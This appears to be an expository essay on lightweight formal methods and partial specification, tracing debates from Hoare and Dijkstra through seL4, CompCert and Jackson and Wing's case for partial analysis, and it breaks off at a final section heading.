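# Lightweight formal methods and partial specification

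## Specifications, proofs and model checkers

Formal methods are ways of describing computer systems in mathematical language and analysing the descriptions, usually with software. Engineers use them to find design mistakes before anyone builds the system, and sometimes to prove that a finished program does what it should. With lightweight formal methods, the engineer describes only part of a system, uses a tool to search that part automatically, and accepts that some errors may be missed. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing argued for this approach in 1996, against a tradition that aimed at complete verification, meaning a machine-checked proof that a system meets its full specification in every case. The choice between partial and complete verification has come up again in AI safety, where proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" seek mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

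### A specification for a shared counter

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. For example, two processes (programs that run at the same time) might share a counter that starts at 0. Each process reads the counter into a private variable, adds one, and writes the result back. The specification is that the counter equals 2 when both processes have finished.

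Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (1990), defined a formal specification language as a notation, a universe of objects that the notation can describe, and an exact rule for which objects satisfy which specifications. On this definition, a program is correct only with respect to some specification, which may leave a great deal out. The line about the counter sets no time limit, allows any intermediate values, and doesn't require the processes to finish. That makes it a partial specification, one that deliberately covers only some parts or properties of a system. Wing thought such gaps were normal, since specifiers want to leave programmers some freedom and can't foresee every situation, but she asked that the gaps be intentional.

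She also pointed to a limit that proof cannot remove. A specification holds only if the system's environment behaves as the specifier assumed, so it is really an implication of the form "if the environment does this, the system does that." For the counter, the assumptions are that no third program writes to it and that each read or write is indivisible. If either assumption is false, a correct proof about the two processes may not apply to the actual machine.

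Even with those assumptions in place, the design has a bug. Call the processes A and B:

| Step | Action | Counter | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | A reads | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A adds one and writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B adds one and writes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both processes have finished and the counter is 1. This is a counterexample, a concrete state or sequence of steps in which a claimed property fails.

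### Testing some runs, exploring all of them

Each process takes two steps, so there are six possible orders. The counter ends at 2 only in the two orders where one process finishes before the other begins. Piterman and Schneider, in *Verification of concurrent programs*, a lecture at Chalmers University of Technology, use this same counter to show why testing works poorly for concurrent programs, because the check at the end sometimes holds and sometimes fails on identical input. The tester doesn't normally choose the order. With processes this short, the first may nearly always finish before the second starts, so the test could pass thousands of times. Testing is even worse at showing whether a system can get stuck, because a tester who has seen every process blocked for an hour still doesn't know that they will stay blocked forever.

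With a model checker, finding the error no longer depends on luck. A model checker is a program that searches the reachable states of a finite design model for a violation of a property. A design model is a formal description of how a design behaves. For the counter, a state records the counter's value, the two private copies, and how far each process has got, which makes about a dozen reachable states. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step until it finds no new states. Along the way it reaches the last row of the table, and it reports the path that led there.

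The usual repair is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. Each process takes the lock before it reads and releases it after it writes. When run on the repaired design, the checker reaches no state in which both processes have finished and the counter is 1. "If both processes have finished, the counter equals 2" is now an invariant, a property that holds in every state the system can reach. The search amounts to a proof of that invariant for two processes.

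An invariant can hold simply because the program makes no progress. If neither process ever managed to take the lock, neither would finish, and the invariant would be true without the counter ever moving. The requirement that the processes eventually finish is a liveness property ("something good eventually happens"), whereas an invariant is a safety property ("nothing bad ever happens"). A finite run can violate a safety property, but only an infinite run can violate a liveness property. Many model checkers handle both kinds, using temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually".

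### Proving it for any number of processes

The search with two processes leaves three processes, or three hundred, unexamined. Running the checker again with three settles three. Covering every number at once takes an argument that doesn't depend on the number, and for the locked counter the argument is short enough to give in full. Suppose *n* processes follow the locking rule, and let *d* be the number that have written so far. Then these statements hold in every reachable state:

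- At most one process holds the lock, and only the holder can be between its read and its write.
- The counter equals *d*.
- If a process has read but not yet written, its private copy equals the counter.

At the start nobody holds the lock and the counter and *d* are both 0, so all of these statements are true. No step can make them false. A process can take the lock only when it is free, which preserves the first statement and does not affect the others. A read sets the private copy equal to the counter, as the third statement requires. A write sets the counter to the private copy plus one. The copy and the counter both equalled *d* before the write, so the counter becomes *d* + 1, which matches the new number of processes that have written. No other process holds a copy that could now be out of date, because no other process holds the lock. Releasing the lock changes nothing else. When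 all the processes have finished, *d* equals *n*, so the counter does too.

The property the engineer cares about, "if all have finished, the counter equals *n*", is too weak for this argument by itself. With two processes, A may have finished with the counter at 1 while B still holds an old copy of 0. The property is true in that state because B hasn't finished, but it becomes false one step later, when B writes 1. The lock makes the state unreachable, but a step-by-step proof has to rule it out explicitly, as the third statement does. Finding the stronger statement is usually the hard part of such a proof.

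For bigger systems people use a theorem prover, a program that helps a person or an AI system build a proof and checks each step. Jackson, in *Alloy* (2019), an article about the design tool of that name, credited provers with very expressive logics and with proofs that a small, simple program can recheck. But he objected that when a person does the proving, it often takes orders of magnitude more effort than writing the formal design. The user also learns little from a failed attempt, because a proof may still exist and the prover supplies no counterexample. In design work, Jackson noted, the property usually does fail at first. Clarke and Wing, however, wrote in *Formal Methods* (1996), a survey of the field, that a person who struggles through a proof often comes away understanding the system much better.

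Proof and exhaustive search can both give a sound analysis, meaning one that never passes a system (or, for exhaustive search, a design model) that violates the property being checked. Testing is not sound. But a sound analysis can still raise false alarms. Model checkers often work on an abstraction, a simplified version of the design that merges many states into one. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in *Turing Lecture* (2009), give the theorem behind this practice: with a suitable abstraction, a property of all runs that holds for the simplified version also holds for the original. However, a property can fail for the simplified version and still hold for the original. For instance, if the counter's design model omits the lock, the lost update reappears, although the real program can't produce it. A person or tool has to check such a counterexample against the original design before anyone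 acts on it.

### Why no tool can answer every question

No program can take any design and any property and always correctly determine whether the design has the property. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true under all interpretations. First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there exists".

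No algorithm can decide every statement in a logic rich enough to describe a program's steps. The usual explanation is that such a logic can express "this program never halts", so the algorithm could determine whether any program halts on a given input, which is impossible. If a program H could determine this, a second program, D, could take the text of any program, use H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and then do the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if it is "loops". When D runs on its own text, either prediction is wrong, so H can't exist.

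This rules out a tool that succeeds on every question, but a tool can still succeed on a particular one, as the locked counter shows. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid statement. If no proof exists, the search may never stop, and there is no general way to tell whether waiting longer will help. As Jackson put it, "something has to give". A tool-maker can restrict the language until every question has a computable answer, but designers then can't express some properties they need. The alternatives are to ask the user for help, as theorem provers do, or to limit how much the analysis covers.

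Verifying a system for every number of processes often runs into this barrier, even when each process is simple. The review of earlier work in *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) notes that, for some ways of connecting processes, this problem is undecidable (no algorithm can always settle it) even if each process has finitely many states. An algorithm can decide which states such a system can reach if each process has one clock, but not if each has two. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves that, for one class of distributed algorithms, verification is decidable for any fixed number of processes but not for all numbers at once, because a procedure for all numbers would also solve a version of the halting problem.

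So proofs for every *n* tend to need help from a person. *Parameterized Verification of Deterministic MPI Programs* (2026) verifies five C programs whose processes communicate through MPI, a standard for passing messages. The proofs hold for any number of processes and any input size, but the user had to supply facts about the messages and write many annotations in the code, an amount the paper calls typical for verifying C.

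### State explosion

Checking a finite design model is decidable because a search through its states must end, but the search may take a long time. The state of the whole system includes the state of each process, so *n* processes with *m* states each can have up to *m*<sup>*n*</sup> combined states. With ten states each, two processes have at most 100 combined states and ten processes have up to ten billion. Data causes the same problem, because a counter with *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> values. This growth in the number of states is called state explosion.

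The search takes little computation per state. For one widely used temporal logic, Emerson and colleagues give a running time proportional to the number of states and transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The difficulty is the number of states, and no algorithm can avoid the blow-up in the worst case unless P equals PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

Typical cases are often easier to check than the worst case. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could store whole sets of states as compact logical formulas instead of listing them one at a time. Listing is adequate for systems of around a million states. McMillan's method handled more than 10<sup>20</sup> on some examples, and later refinements handled more than 10<sup>120</sup>, on systems regular enough for the formulas to stay small.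 Another technique, partial order reduction, uses the fact that some steps don't affect each other. In the original counter, A's read followed by B's read leads to the same state as the reverse order, so a checker can often skip one of the two orders.

### The tools of the early 1990s

Engineers at that time could write specifications in languages such as Z, VDM and Larch. These languages describe a system's states with mathematical structures such as sets and functions, and describe each operation by what must hold before and after it. Wing specified the same symbol table, a store of keys and values, in all three. In each version, looking up a key requires that the key be present and leaves the table unchanged. She thought the greatest benefit of a specification often came from the effort of writing it precisely.

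Provers such as HOL, Nqthm and PVS could handle substantial proofs, though mostly specialists used them. In 1995, for example, a team of three used a related prover, ACL2, to prove the division microcode of an AMD processor correct. The work took about nine weeks, and the team found mistakes in the informal proof they had started from.

Model checkers such as SMV and SPIN had their successes on hardware and communication protocols. In 1992 Edmund Clarke and his students used SMV to check the IEEE Futurebus+ standard's rules for keeping several processors' copies of memory consistent. They found errors that informal checking had missed, according to Clarke and Wing. The same year, David Dill's group at Stanford checked a similar protocol with its own tool, Murphi. The group verified only small instances because the full state space could be very large, but it still found several errors in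 a protocol that engineers had already simulated and even implemented.

Model checkers were harder to apply to software. Hardware and protocols tend to have simple states and difficult timing, while in a lot of software, as Jackson explains, the difficulty is in the state itself, which is made up of structures such as trees, lists, tables and graphs. Early model checkers such as SMV couldn't express these structures. SPIN allowed richer states, but a designer who wanted to know whether a chain of friends connects two users of a social network typically had to program the search by hand. The designer could describe the chain directly in Z, but someone then had to do the proof.

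## The case for proving systems completely correct

In the late 1960s Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare began to argue that programmers should prove their programs correct instead of relying on tests. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) started from the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

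Someone who tests the circuit without looking inside can try only a sample of its inputs, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. This is why Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The problem gets worse as programs grow. If a program has *N* components, each correct with probability *p*, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For a thousand components at 99% each, that is about 1 in 23,000. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing case for correctness has to come from the program's internal structure.

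### A proof for every input

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), supplied rules for reasoning about that structure. He wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. One of his examples divides *x* by *y* by repeated subtraction, to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*:

1. Set *r* to *x* and *q* to 0.
2. While *y* ≤ *r*, subtract *y* from *r* and add 1 to *q*.

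The claim is that at the end *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, with *r* less than *y*. The equation holds after line 1, because *x* = *x* + *y* × 0. Each pass through the loop lowers *r* by *y* and raises *y* × *q* by *y*, so their sum stays the same. The loop stops only when *r* is less than *y*. This argument covers every pair of non-negative integers, without sampling.

Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program finishes. If *y* is 0, the program's subtraction changes nothing and its loop runs forever, but the proof is still valid because it only concerns runs that end. Dijkstra wanted programmers to supply a termination proof for every loop they wrote.

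In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) thought it a mistake to write a program first and prove it correct afterwards. Program and proof should "grow hand in hand". The programmer asks what a convincing proof would look like, then writes a program to fit it. An overlooked case then appears as a gap in the proof before it becomes a bug in the code. Dijkstra predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, people would build systems as demanding as the hardest of 1972, virtually free of bugs, with a few percent of the labour such systems then took.

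Hoare was more cautious about the date, but he also expected proof to save money. Testing often took more than half the time on a project, and he called the cost of some errors, such as a lost spacecraft or a world war, almost incalculable. Jackson and Wing later claimed the opposite, that complete proof costs too much. Hoare also expected proof to help with maintenance, since a programmer could safely replace any subroutine with another that met the same specification. He hoped that people would eventually prove the program, its compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and the hardware design correct, so that only the electronics could fail.

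### The objection from mathematics

By 1979 nobody had verified a working system of any size, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nobody would. They pointed out that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because someone has written down a proof. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, as they read it, restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Program proofs are long and shallow, and nobody would want to read them, so they could never earn trust this way.

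De Millo and colleagues had other objections that didn't depend on the comparison with mathematics. A program's requirements start out as an informal idea, so the step from that idea to a formal specification must be informal too. Real specifications are huge and change daily or even hourly, and a one-line change to a program can invalidate everything known about it. The critics also worried about overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

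Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, replied in a letter to the editor. He thought the article made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and accepting a version of it that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he conceded that there were quite a few of them.

The most important reply is that machines now check the proofs. Mathematicians need readers partly because people make mistakes in long deductions and overlook other people's. A theorem prover checks every step. De Millo and colleagues had considered automation and called trust in it blind faith. But when a small program can recheck the proofs, people can examine that program closely, and they gain more experience with it from every proof that relies on it. The 1979 objection still applies to the specification and the assumptions, which someone has to read even though nobody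 has to read the proof.

### Reliable software without proof

Predictions of disaster without proof also held up poorly. Hardly any of the world's software had been formally proved correct, yet Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, noted that telephone exchanges running tens of millions of lines of code, updated thousands of times a year, had become more reliable. One analysis attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of those to software errors.

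Hoare attributed software's reliability to ordinary engineering: careful reviews, rigorous tests, years of fixing errors in products already in use, and defensive over-design. To explain why debugging succeeds, he supposed that some bugs cause failures almost immediately, so programmers find and remove them, while a larger number hardly ever cause failures, so users can live with them. Formal methods had played only a small direct part, though Hoare thought their concepts had shaped good practice.

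In *Retrospective* (2009) he went further and wrote that he had been "spectacularly wrong" to expect testing to become less effective as programs grew. He thought his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, when each supports the other. But he now saw a stronger reason for proof than accidents, because hackers exploit flaws that no reasonable testing strategy could remove. This changes the implications of his two populations of bugs, since a bug that strikes one user in a billion does little harm until an attacker looks for it. Dijkstra's argument about unsampled inputs is also much stronger when an attacker chooses the input.

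### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so an attacker who finds a flaw there may gain control of the rest of the system. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believed to be the first machine-checked proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and refinement, a method that connects a short description of what a system does to the code that implements it.

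The team described the kernel at three levels. For the scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a running sequence of instructions), the levels are roughly as follows:

- The abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose any runnable thread, or an idle thread that does no work.
- The executable specification has it search a set of queues from the highest priority down and take the first runnable thread it finds, or the idle thread if it finds none.
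- The C code carries out this search with pointers, arrays and tightly packed bits.

To connect two levels, the team first defines when a lower-level state matches an upper-level state. They then prove that whenever the states match and the lower level takes a step, the upper level permits a step after which the states match again. For example, when the executable specification picks thread *t* from a queue, it has checked that *t* is runnable, so the abstract scheduler could have picked *t* too. If the search finds no runnable thread, the idle thread runs, which the abstract specification also permits. Since the levels start in matching states, repeating the argument covers runs of any length.

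The team proved this for every operation, from the C code to the executable specification and from there to the abstract one. The abstract specification therefore allows everything the C code does. To prove that the kernel never does something forbidden, one can often prove it for the abstract specification instead, which is much simpler. But even a full specification leaves choices open. A kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy the abstract description of the scheduler. Only the executable specification, with its fixed priority order, rules that out.

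As with the locked counter, most of the work went into finding invariants strong enough for the step-by-step argument. The team proved more than 150 invariants, one of which is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. In the proof connecting the two specifications, the team spent about 80% of its effort on invariants.

The whole seL4 proof came to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues, who had built the tools, expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 8 person-years, including the proof, compared with an estimated 4 for conventional development with no assurance. A less experienced team might well take longer.

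Use of the kernel in student projects and work on a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144, many of them simple slips that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. The proof also established that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer.

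Those assumptions were substantial in 2009. The team assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. They also left out about 1,200 lines of startup code and covered only single-processor machines. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the kernel's binary code matches the C, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls.

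Klein and colleagues couldn't measure precisely how much effort it takes to change a verified system, but their experience helps test the claim that every modification means starting again. A simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. A change to how threads reply to messages affected under 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. De Millo and colleagues were therefore right that a small edit can invalidate a disproportionate amount of a proof, but most of the proof still held.

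### CompCert and random testing

Compilers are a better subject for proof than kernels because it is easy to state what a correct one does. The machine code it produces must behave as the source program allows. Xavier Leroy wrote CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, and proved it correct with the theorem prover Coq. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. CompCert translates a program in more than ten passes, and Leroy could prove each one separately. The code it produced ran 12% slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimisation level.

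An independent group, Yang, Chen and colleagues, then tested it hard with Csmith, a program they built to generate random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Testers can compile each program with several compilers and compare how the results behave. In three years the group reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid input and also silently produced wrong code.

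Csmith also found bugs in CompCert. Fisher and colleagues trace them to the front end, which Leroy had not yet verified, and to the description of the hardware on which the proof relied. Csmith found none in the middle of the compiler, where all the other compilers had bugs. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

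These test results are strong evidence for proof, although by Dijkstra's own rule they can't show that CompCert has no bugs. The tests found errors in every other compiler, and the errors they found in CompCert were outside what Leroy had proved. Part of the difference may be because CompCert optimises less aggressively than compilers such as GCC, which leaves less room for errors.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

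The HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had professional attackers test verified software. At the start, a "red team" had six weeks with the documentation and source code of several vehicles, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it had no memory errors such as buffer overflows, dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message. The red team again had six weeks and full access to the source, but this time could not break in. The proofs may not fully explain the improvement, since the original quadcopter had no security at all and the new one checked who was sending it commands.

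The next trial was a better test of verification itself. The researchers installed seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions, one for critical code and the other for an unverified camera application running on Linux. Boeing did something similar with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with administrator privileges. In six weeks they could not break out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle. During one quadcopter flight they launched a full attack from on board and destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

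A failed attack is still a test, and the rules excluded physical access and attacks on hardware. Within those limits, the partitions stayed separate where the theorem implied they would. But most of the software on these vehicles had not been proved fully correct. The researchers had completely verified a small kernel, proved selected properties of other critical code, and relied on the kernel to isolate the rest.

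Fisher and colleagues recommended complete proof for components that many others depend on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic algorithms, but they also advised, "Don't verify all code." In 2017, before AI systems could write such proofs, they thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software to that standard, and thought most software didn't need it.

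## The case for partial specification

Jackson and Wing made the original argument for lightweight formal methods in *Lightweight formal methods* (1996), a piece of less than a thousand words. It was part of a magazine roundtable, *An Invitation to Formal Methods* (1996), in which Bowen, Butler and colleagues discussed whether formal methods were a practical route to reliable software. "Except in safety-critical work", Jackson and Wing wrote, full verification cost too much, and early detection of errors was a more realistic goal. They didn't deny that a complete proof is worth having, and because they exempted safety-critical work, a verified kernel in a helicopter is not a counterexample to their argument.

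### Why tools should look for errors

Jackson and Wing conceded that engineers can get many of the benefits of formal methods without being formal. Anyone can think carefully about sets and functions without learning Z, and a shared notation helps a team communicate even if its symbols have no exact meaning. But informal methods can't provide mechanical analysis of how a system behaves. A program can check a flow diagram for unlabelled boxes, but that check finds faults only in the drawing.

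In their survey later that year, Clarke and Wing kept Wing's earlier view that the main benefit of a specification is what people learn by writing it. Both claims can be true, since one is about the benefit unique to formal methods and the other is about the largest benefit. But they lead to different advice. If understanding matters most, a specification can be worth writing even if nobody runs a tool on it. One of the survey's cases supports this. An industry group tried to write English requirements for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system required on commercial aircraft in US airspace. The effort collapsed because the system was too complex, and university researchers wrote a formal specification instead.

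Jackson and Wing wrote that, over several decades of experience with theorem provers, proof had cost about ten times as much as specification, and that specification alone was often more than a project could afford. At that ratio, a team that spends one month on a specification needs ten more for the proof. Halving the specification work would save two weeks out of eleven months, while automating the analysis could save most of the other ten months. Jackson and Wing wanted both savings, because they expected industry to ignore formal methods until they brought immediate benefits without a second big investment.

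Jackson and Wing gave the ratio as a rule of thumb, without supporting figures. The later seL4 proof took five to nine times as much work as designing and writing the kernel, depending on whether the reusable tools and libraries count. The comparison isn't exact, because the kernel work included coding as well as design, but it suggests that Jackson and Wing weren't exaggerating.

Their claim that specification alone is often too expensive looks weaker. Clarke and Wing describe how IBM and Oxford University used Z to specify part of CICS, a transaction-processing system with thousands of installations. IBM estimated that this cut the total development cost of the new release by 9%. Praxis, a British company, used formal methods throughout the development of an information display system for London's air traffic controllers. Its productivity was at least as good as on comparable informal projects,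 and the delivered software had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines, two to ten times better than similar systems. Clarke and Wing selected these projects as success stories, so they don't show what specification would cost an average project, but they do show that it can pay for itself. Clarke and Wing mention no proof of either complete system.

The last premise is that most specifications contain errors. Good evidence for this comes from AT&T, where between 1989 and 1992 a team of five formalised 145 requirements for a telephone protocol and checked the design with a special-purpose model checker. They found 112 errors in the design, and about 55% of the original requirements were logically inconsistent.

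For the talk *tractable object models*, Jackson (2000) described a railway in an early version of Alloy, starting at midnight the night before. The model had one-way track segments, connectors where segments meet, trains, and gates that could stop a train from leaving its segment. He first asked the tool to show him any track layout without loops. It found none with up to three objects of each kind. He had accidentally required every connector to have a segment leading out of it, which ruled out layouts without loops because their tracks have to end somewhere.

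Jackson then claimed that his rule for opening the gates would keep the trains apart. The tool produced a case in which a train appeared from nowhere, so he added a constraint that the set of trains stays the same. In the second case, a train entered a segment that looped back, and he decided to exclude such layouts. In the third, a train ran into another on the next segment, so he changed the gate rule. The fourth involved a strange arrangement of overlapping segments, and he stopped there.

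A theorem prover is little use to a designer whose claims are false, because false claims have no proofs. Since no tool can settle every question, Jackson and Wing gave up finding proofs so that tools could detect errors reliably. This makes most sense early in a design, when nearly every claim is false. It makes less sense later, because a tool that only finds errors can't show that a claim is true once the designer has fixed the last error.

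### Four kinds of partiality

Jackson and Wing proposed partiality in language, modelling, analysis and composition. A project can be partial in any one of these while staying strict about the rest.

Partiality in language means restricting what a designer can write so that a tool can analyse it. The designer gives up any property the smaller language can't express. Jackson and Wing thought people had judged specification languages almost entirely on expressiveness. They called it a mistake to treat Z as a general mathematical notation, since tools added as an afterthought could do little more than type checking, which catches mismatches such as adding a number to a name.

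How much a restricted language limits its users depends on the subject. Alloy, for example, allows sets of objects but not sets of sets. In his 2017 keynote, *The Alloyed Joys of Software Engineering Research*, Jackson said he still found it generally straightforward to translate Z into Alloy. A colleague turned 50 pages of Z from Tokeneer, a Praxis project for the US National Security Agency, into 1,200 lines of Alloy. Some properties that seem to need a more expressive language can also be rephrased, so that "send the packet to the nearest neighbour" becomes "no other neighbour is closer". But standard Alloy couldn't search for a program that behaves correctly in every state, so researchers had to build an extension. In *Alloy*, Jackson also called the language unsuitable for heavily numerical work. Analysis can still be complete when the language is restricted, as in SMV, which searched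 every state of whatever its limited language could describe.

Partiality in modelling means leaving out parts of the system. Jackson and Wing thought this unavoidable for anything large, so designers had to choose which details were worth specifying. They wanted engineers to know, before writing a specification, what it was for, which risks it should reduce and where it would fall short. No analysis can find an error in something the designer left out. Jackson's railway model recorded which segment a train was on but not its position within the segment, so the tool could never have found a collision caused by a train that needed too long to stop.

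Jackson and Wing compared their approach to a surgical laser, which has less power and covers less area than a lightbulb but uses its energy more efficiently. This works if engineers know which part of a system to analyse, but if they misjudge the risks, they will carefully analyse the wrong part. The analysis of the chosen part can still be as rigorous as they want. For the quadcopter in the HACMS programme, researchers proved selected properties of the critical code and left the camera software unverified.

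According to a lecture slide from the University of Washington's *Analyzing specifications*, a partial analysis either gives a specific counterexample or fails to find one, although one may exist. A counterexample is a genuine violation in the design model. If the tool finds none, that result covers only the cases it examined, so the analysis isn't sound for the design as a whole. Jackson's small scope hypothesis is a bet that most errors show up in small cases.

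A designer can accept this limit without restricting the language. Jasmin Blanchette's tool Nitpick, which Jackson describes in *Alloy*, searches for counterexamples to claims in Isabelle/HOL, the expressive logic used for the seL4 proof. Finding one spares the user weeks of trying to prove something false, and if Nitpick finds none, the user can go on to attempt the proof.

Partial specification saves work, but it also creates work when the specifications have to be combined. A large system needs many partial specifications, and someone has to check whether they are consistent. Jackson and Wing admitted that this problem was not well understood. Most languages let a specifier assemble a whole from its parts, but partial specifications are often overlapping views of the same thing.

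In *Conjunction as Composition* (1993), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had already proposed a rule for combining such views. The specifier translates every partial specification into the same logic and joins them with "and". They are consistent if at least one possible system satisfies them all. Each view can then use whichever notation suits it, and the views can overlap or leave gaps. But the paper does not cover consistency checking in depth, and consistency in this sense can be a weak result. Suppose that when a subscriber is busy, one specification always sends callers to voicemail, while another, for call waiting, always puts them through with a warning tone. The two are consistent, because a telephone system in which nobody is ever busy satisfies both.

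Unless engineers work out how the views fit together, they can't be sure that the views agree, however thoroughly they have analysed each one. Even two components that each have a full specification and a complete proof can fail together if they make incompatible assumptions about each other.

### Is this only testing?

A model checker that exhausts an enormous state space finds bugs much more reliably than testing, which samples a minute proportion of cases. Jackson and Wing acknowledged the common objection that their approach reduces analysis to testing. A tool that no longer produces proofs seems to share the weakness Dijkstra saw in testing, since it can't show that bugs are absent. They replied that people had made too much of this weakness, and that the real trouble with testing is that it fails to show the bugs that are present.

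Alloy's analysis can cover far more states than testing. Jackson's 2017 keynote describes five telephone users, five calls and five devices. Each user may or may not be in each call, and may or may not be linked to each device, which makes 50 yes-or-no facts and 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, possible states. Alloy's analysis covers them all, whereas testing a million per second would take about 36 years. Jackson also argued in *Alloy* that testing takes more effort, because the engineer has to write many test cases, while a checker needs only the property.

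Clarke and Wing report that in 1996 a verification team at Bell Labs offered to check an almost finished design for a data transmitter, in which nobody expected to find errors. In five hours the team wrote six properties and verified five. The sixth failed because of a bug that many hours of simulation had missed and that would at least have slowed the channel.

Exhaustive search can find bugs that testing misses, as the reply says, but Jackson and Wing's example doesn't quite answer the objection. A model checker that exhausts a finite state space does show the absence of a bug, at least in the design model, as it did for two processes sharing the locked counter. The objection applies to searches that stop short of the real system's size, and these can miss errors that an ordinary test would catch. For example, an exhaustive search of lists with up to five entries will miss a bug that appears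 only when a list has more than 1,000 entries, but one test with a list that long will reveal it. A test also runs the actual program, including any mistakes programmers made after the design was finished.

Finding more bugs may also not be enough to protect software from the hackers who later worried Hoare. Jackson and Wing's exception for safety-critical work covers some of the systems hackers attack, though they didn't define the term. But much everyday software probably needs stronger assurance now than it seemed to need in 1996.

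### Errors nobody thought to specify

Jackson kept to the main argument in later talks. In *Lightweight Formal Methods*, Jackson (2001) again limited the argument to everyday software, where market pressure rules out full-scale formal methods. He promised "immediate benefit at relatively low cost" from a small language and a fully automatic analysis that would find errors and run simulations. In a simulation, the designer asks for examples of what the design model allows without stating a property to check, much as Jackson did when he asked for a railway without loops.

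Jackson came to value simulation more over time, and wrote in *Alloy* that its developers had underestimated it. The examples simulation generates invariably expose basic misunderstandings about the design and about which properties matter. They can also reveal that a model is so tightly constrained that checks on it are worthless. Before Jackson fixed his railway model, it allowed no track without loops, so any claim about such track would have passed.

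By 2019 Jackson thought that people often overrated verification as a way to prevent failures. He took his reason from the architect and design theorist Christopher Alexander: designs usually fail because nobody knew the right specification, and less often because the design violated the one they had. Designers tend to discover what they missed when people start using the product. Simulation can reveal some of these omissions earlier, but a check covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Jackson gave no count of failures to support "usually", so this is an experienced designer's judgement.

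If he is right, the point counts against lightweight checking as much as against complete proof. A bounded search for violations of the wrong property takes less work than a proof of that property, but it is no more relevant. His point is also hard to reconcile with the 1996 advice to know exactly which risks a specification addresses before writing it, because a designer who doesn't yet know the risks may have to write a rough model and look at examples to find them. The argument about saving effort still holds, since a model that took little work is easier to throw away, but the model then serves mainly for exploration.

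Jackson had been moving in this direction for some time. *Correct or usable?*, a 2016 talk by Jackson and Mandana Vaziri, listed three limits on traditional verification: usability, the unknowable properties of the environment, and the inadequacy of specifications for capturing what users want. The speakers wanted to combine verification with clearer concepts in application design and with higher-level building blocks that are correct by construction.

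In his 2017 keynote he also conceded that lightweight specification was harder than he had thought. He said that writing constraints instead of step-by-step instructions "can be maddening", and that debugging them is even harder. He had concluded that abstraction is very difficult, and that most programmers can't draw a basic diagram of the kinds of data in a system and how they relate. This is a problem for the plan to make specification easier, because a simpler language and a faster tool reduce the work of writing and checking a model, but someone still has to decide what belongs in it.

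### What counts as lightweight

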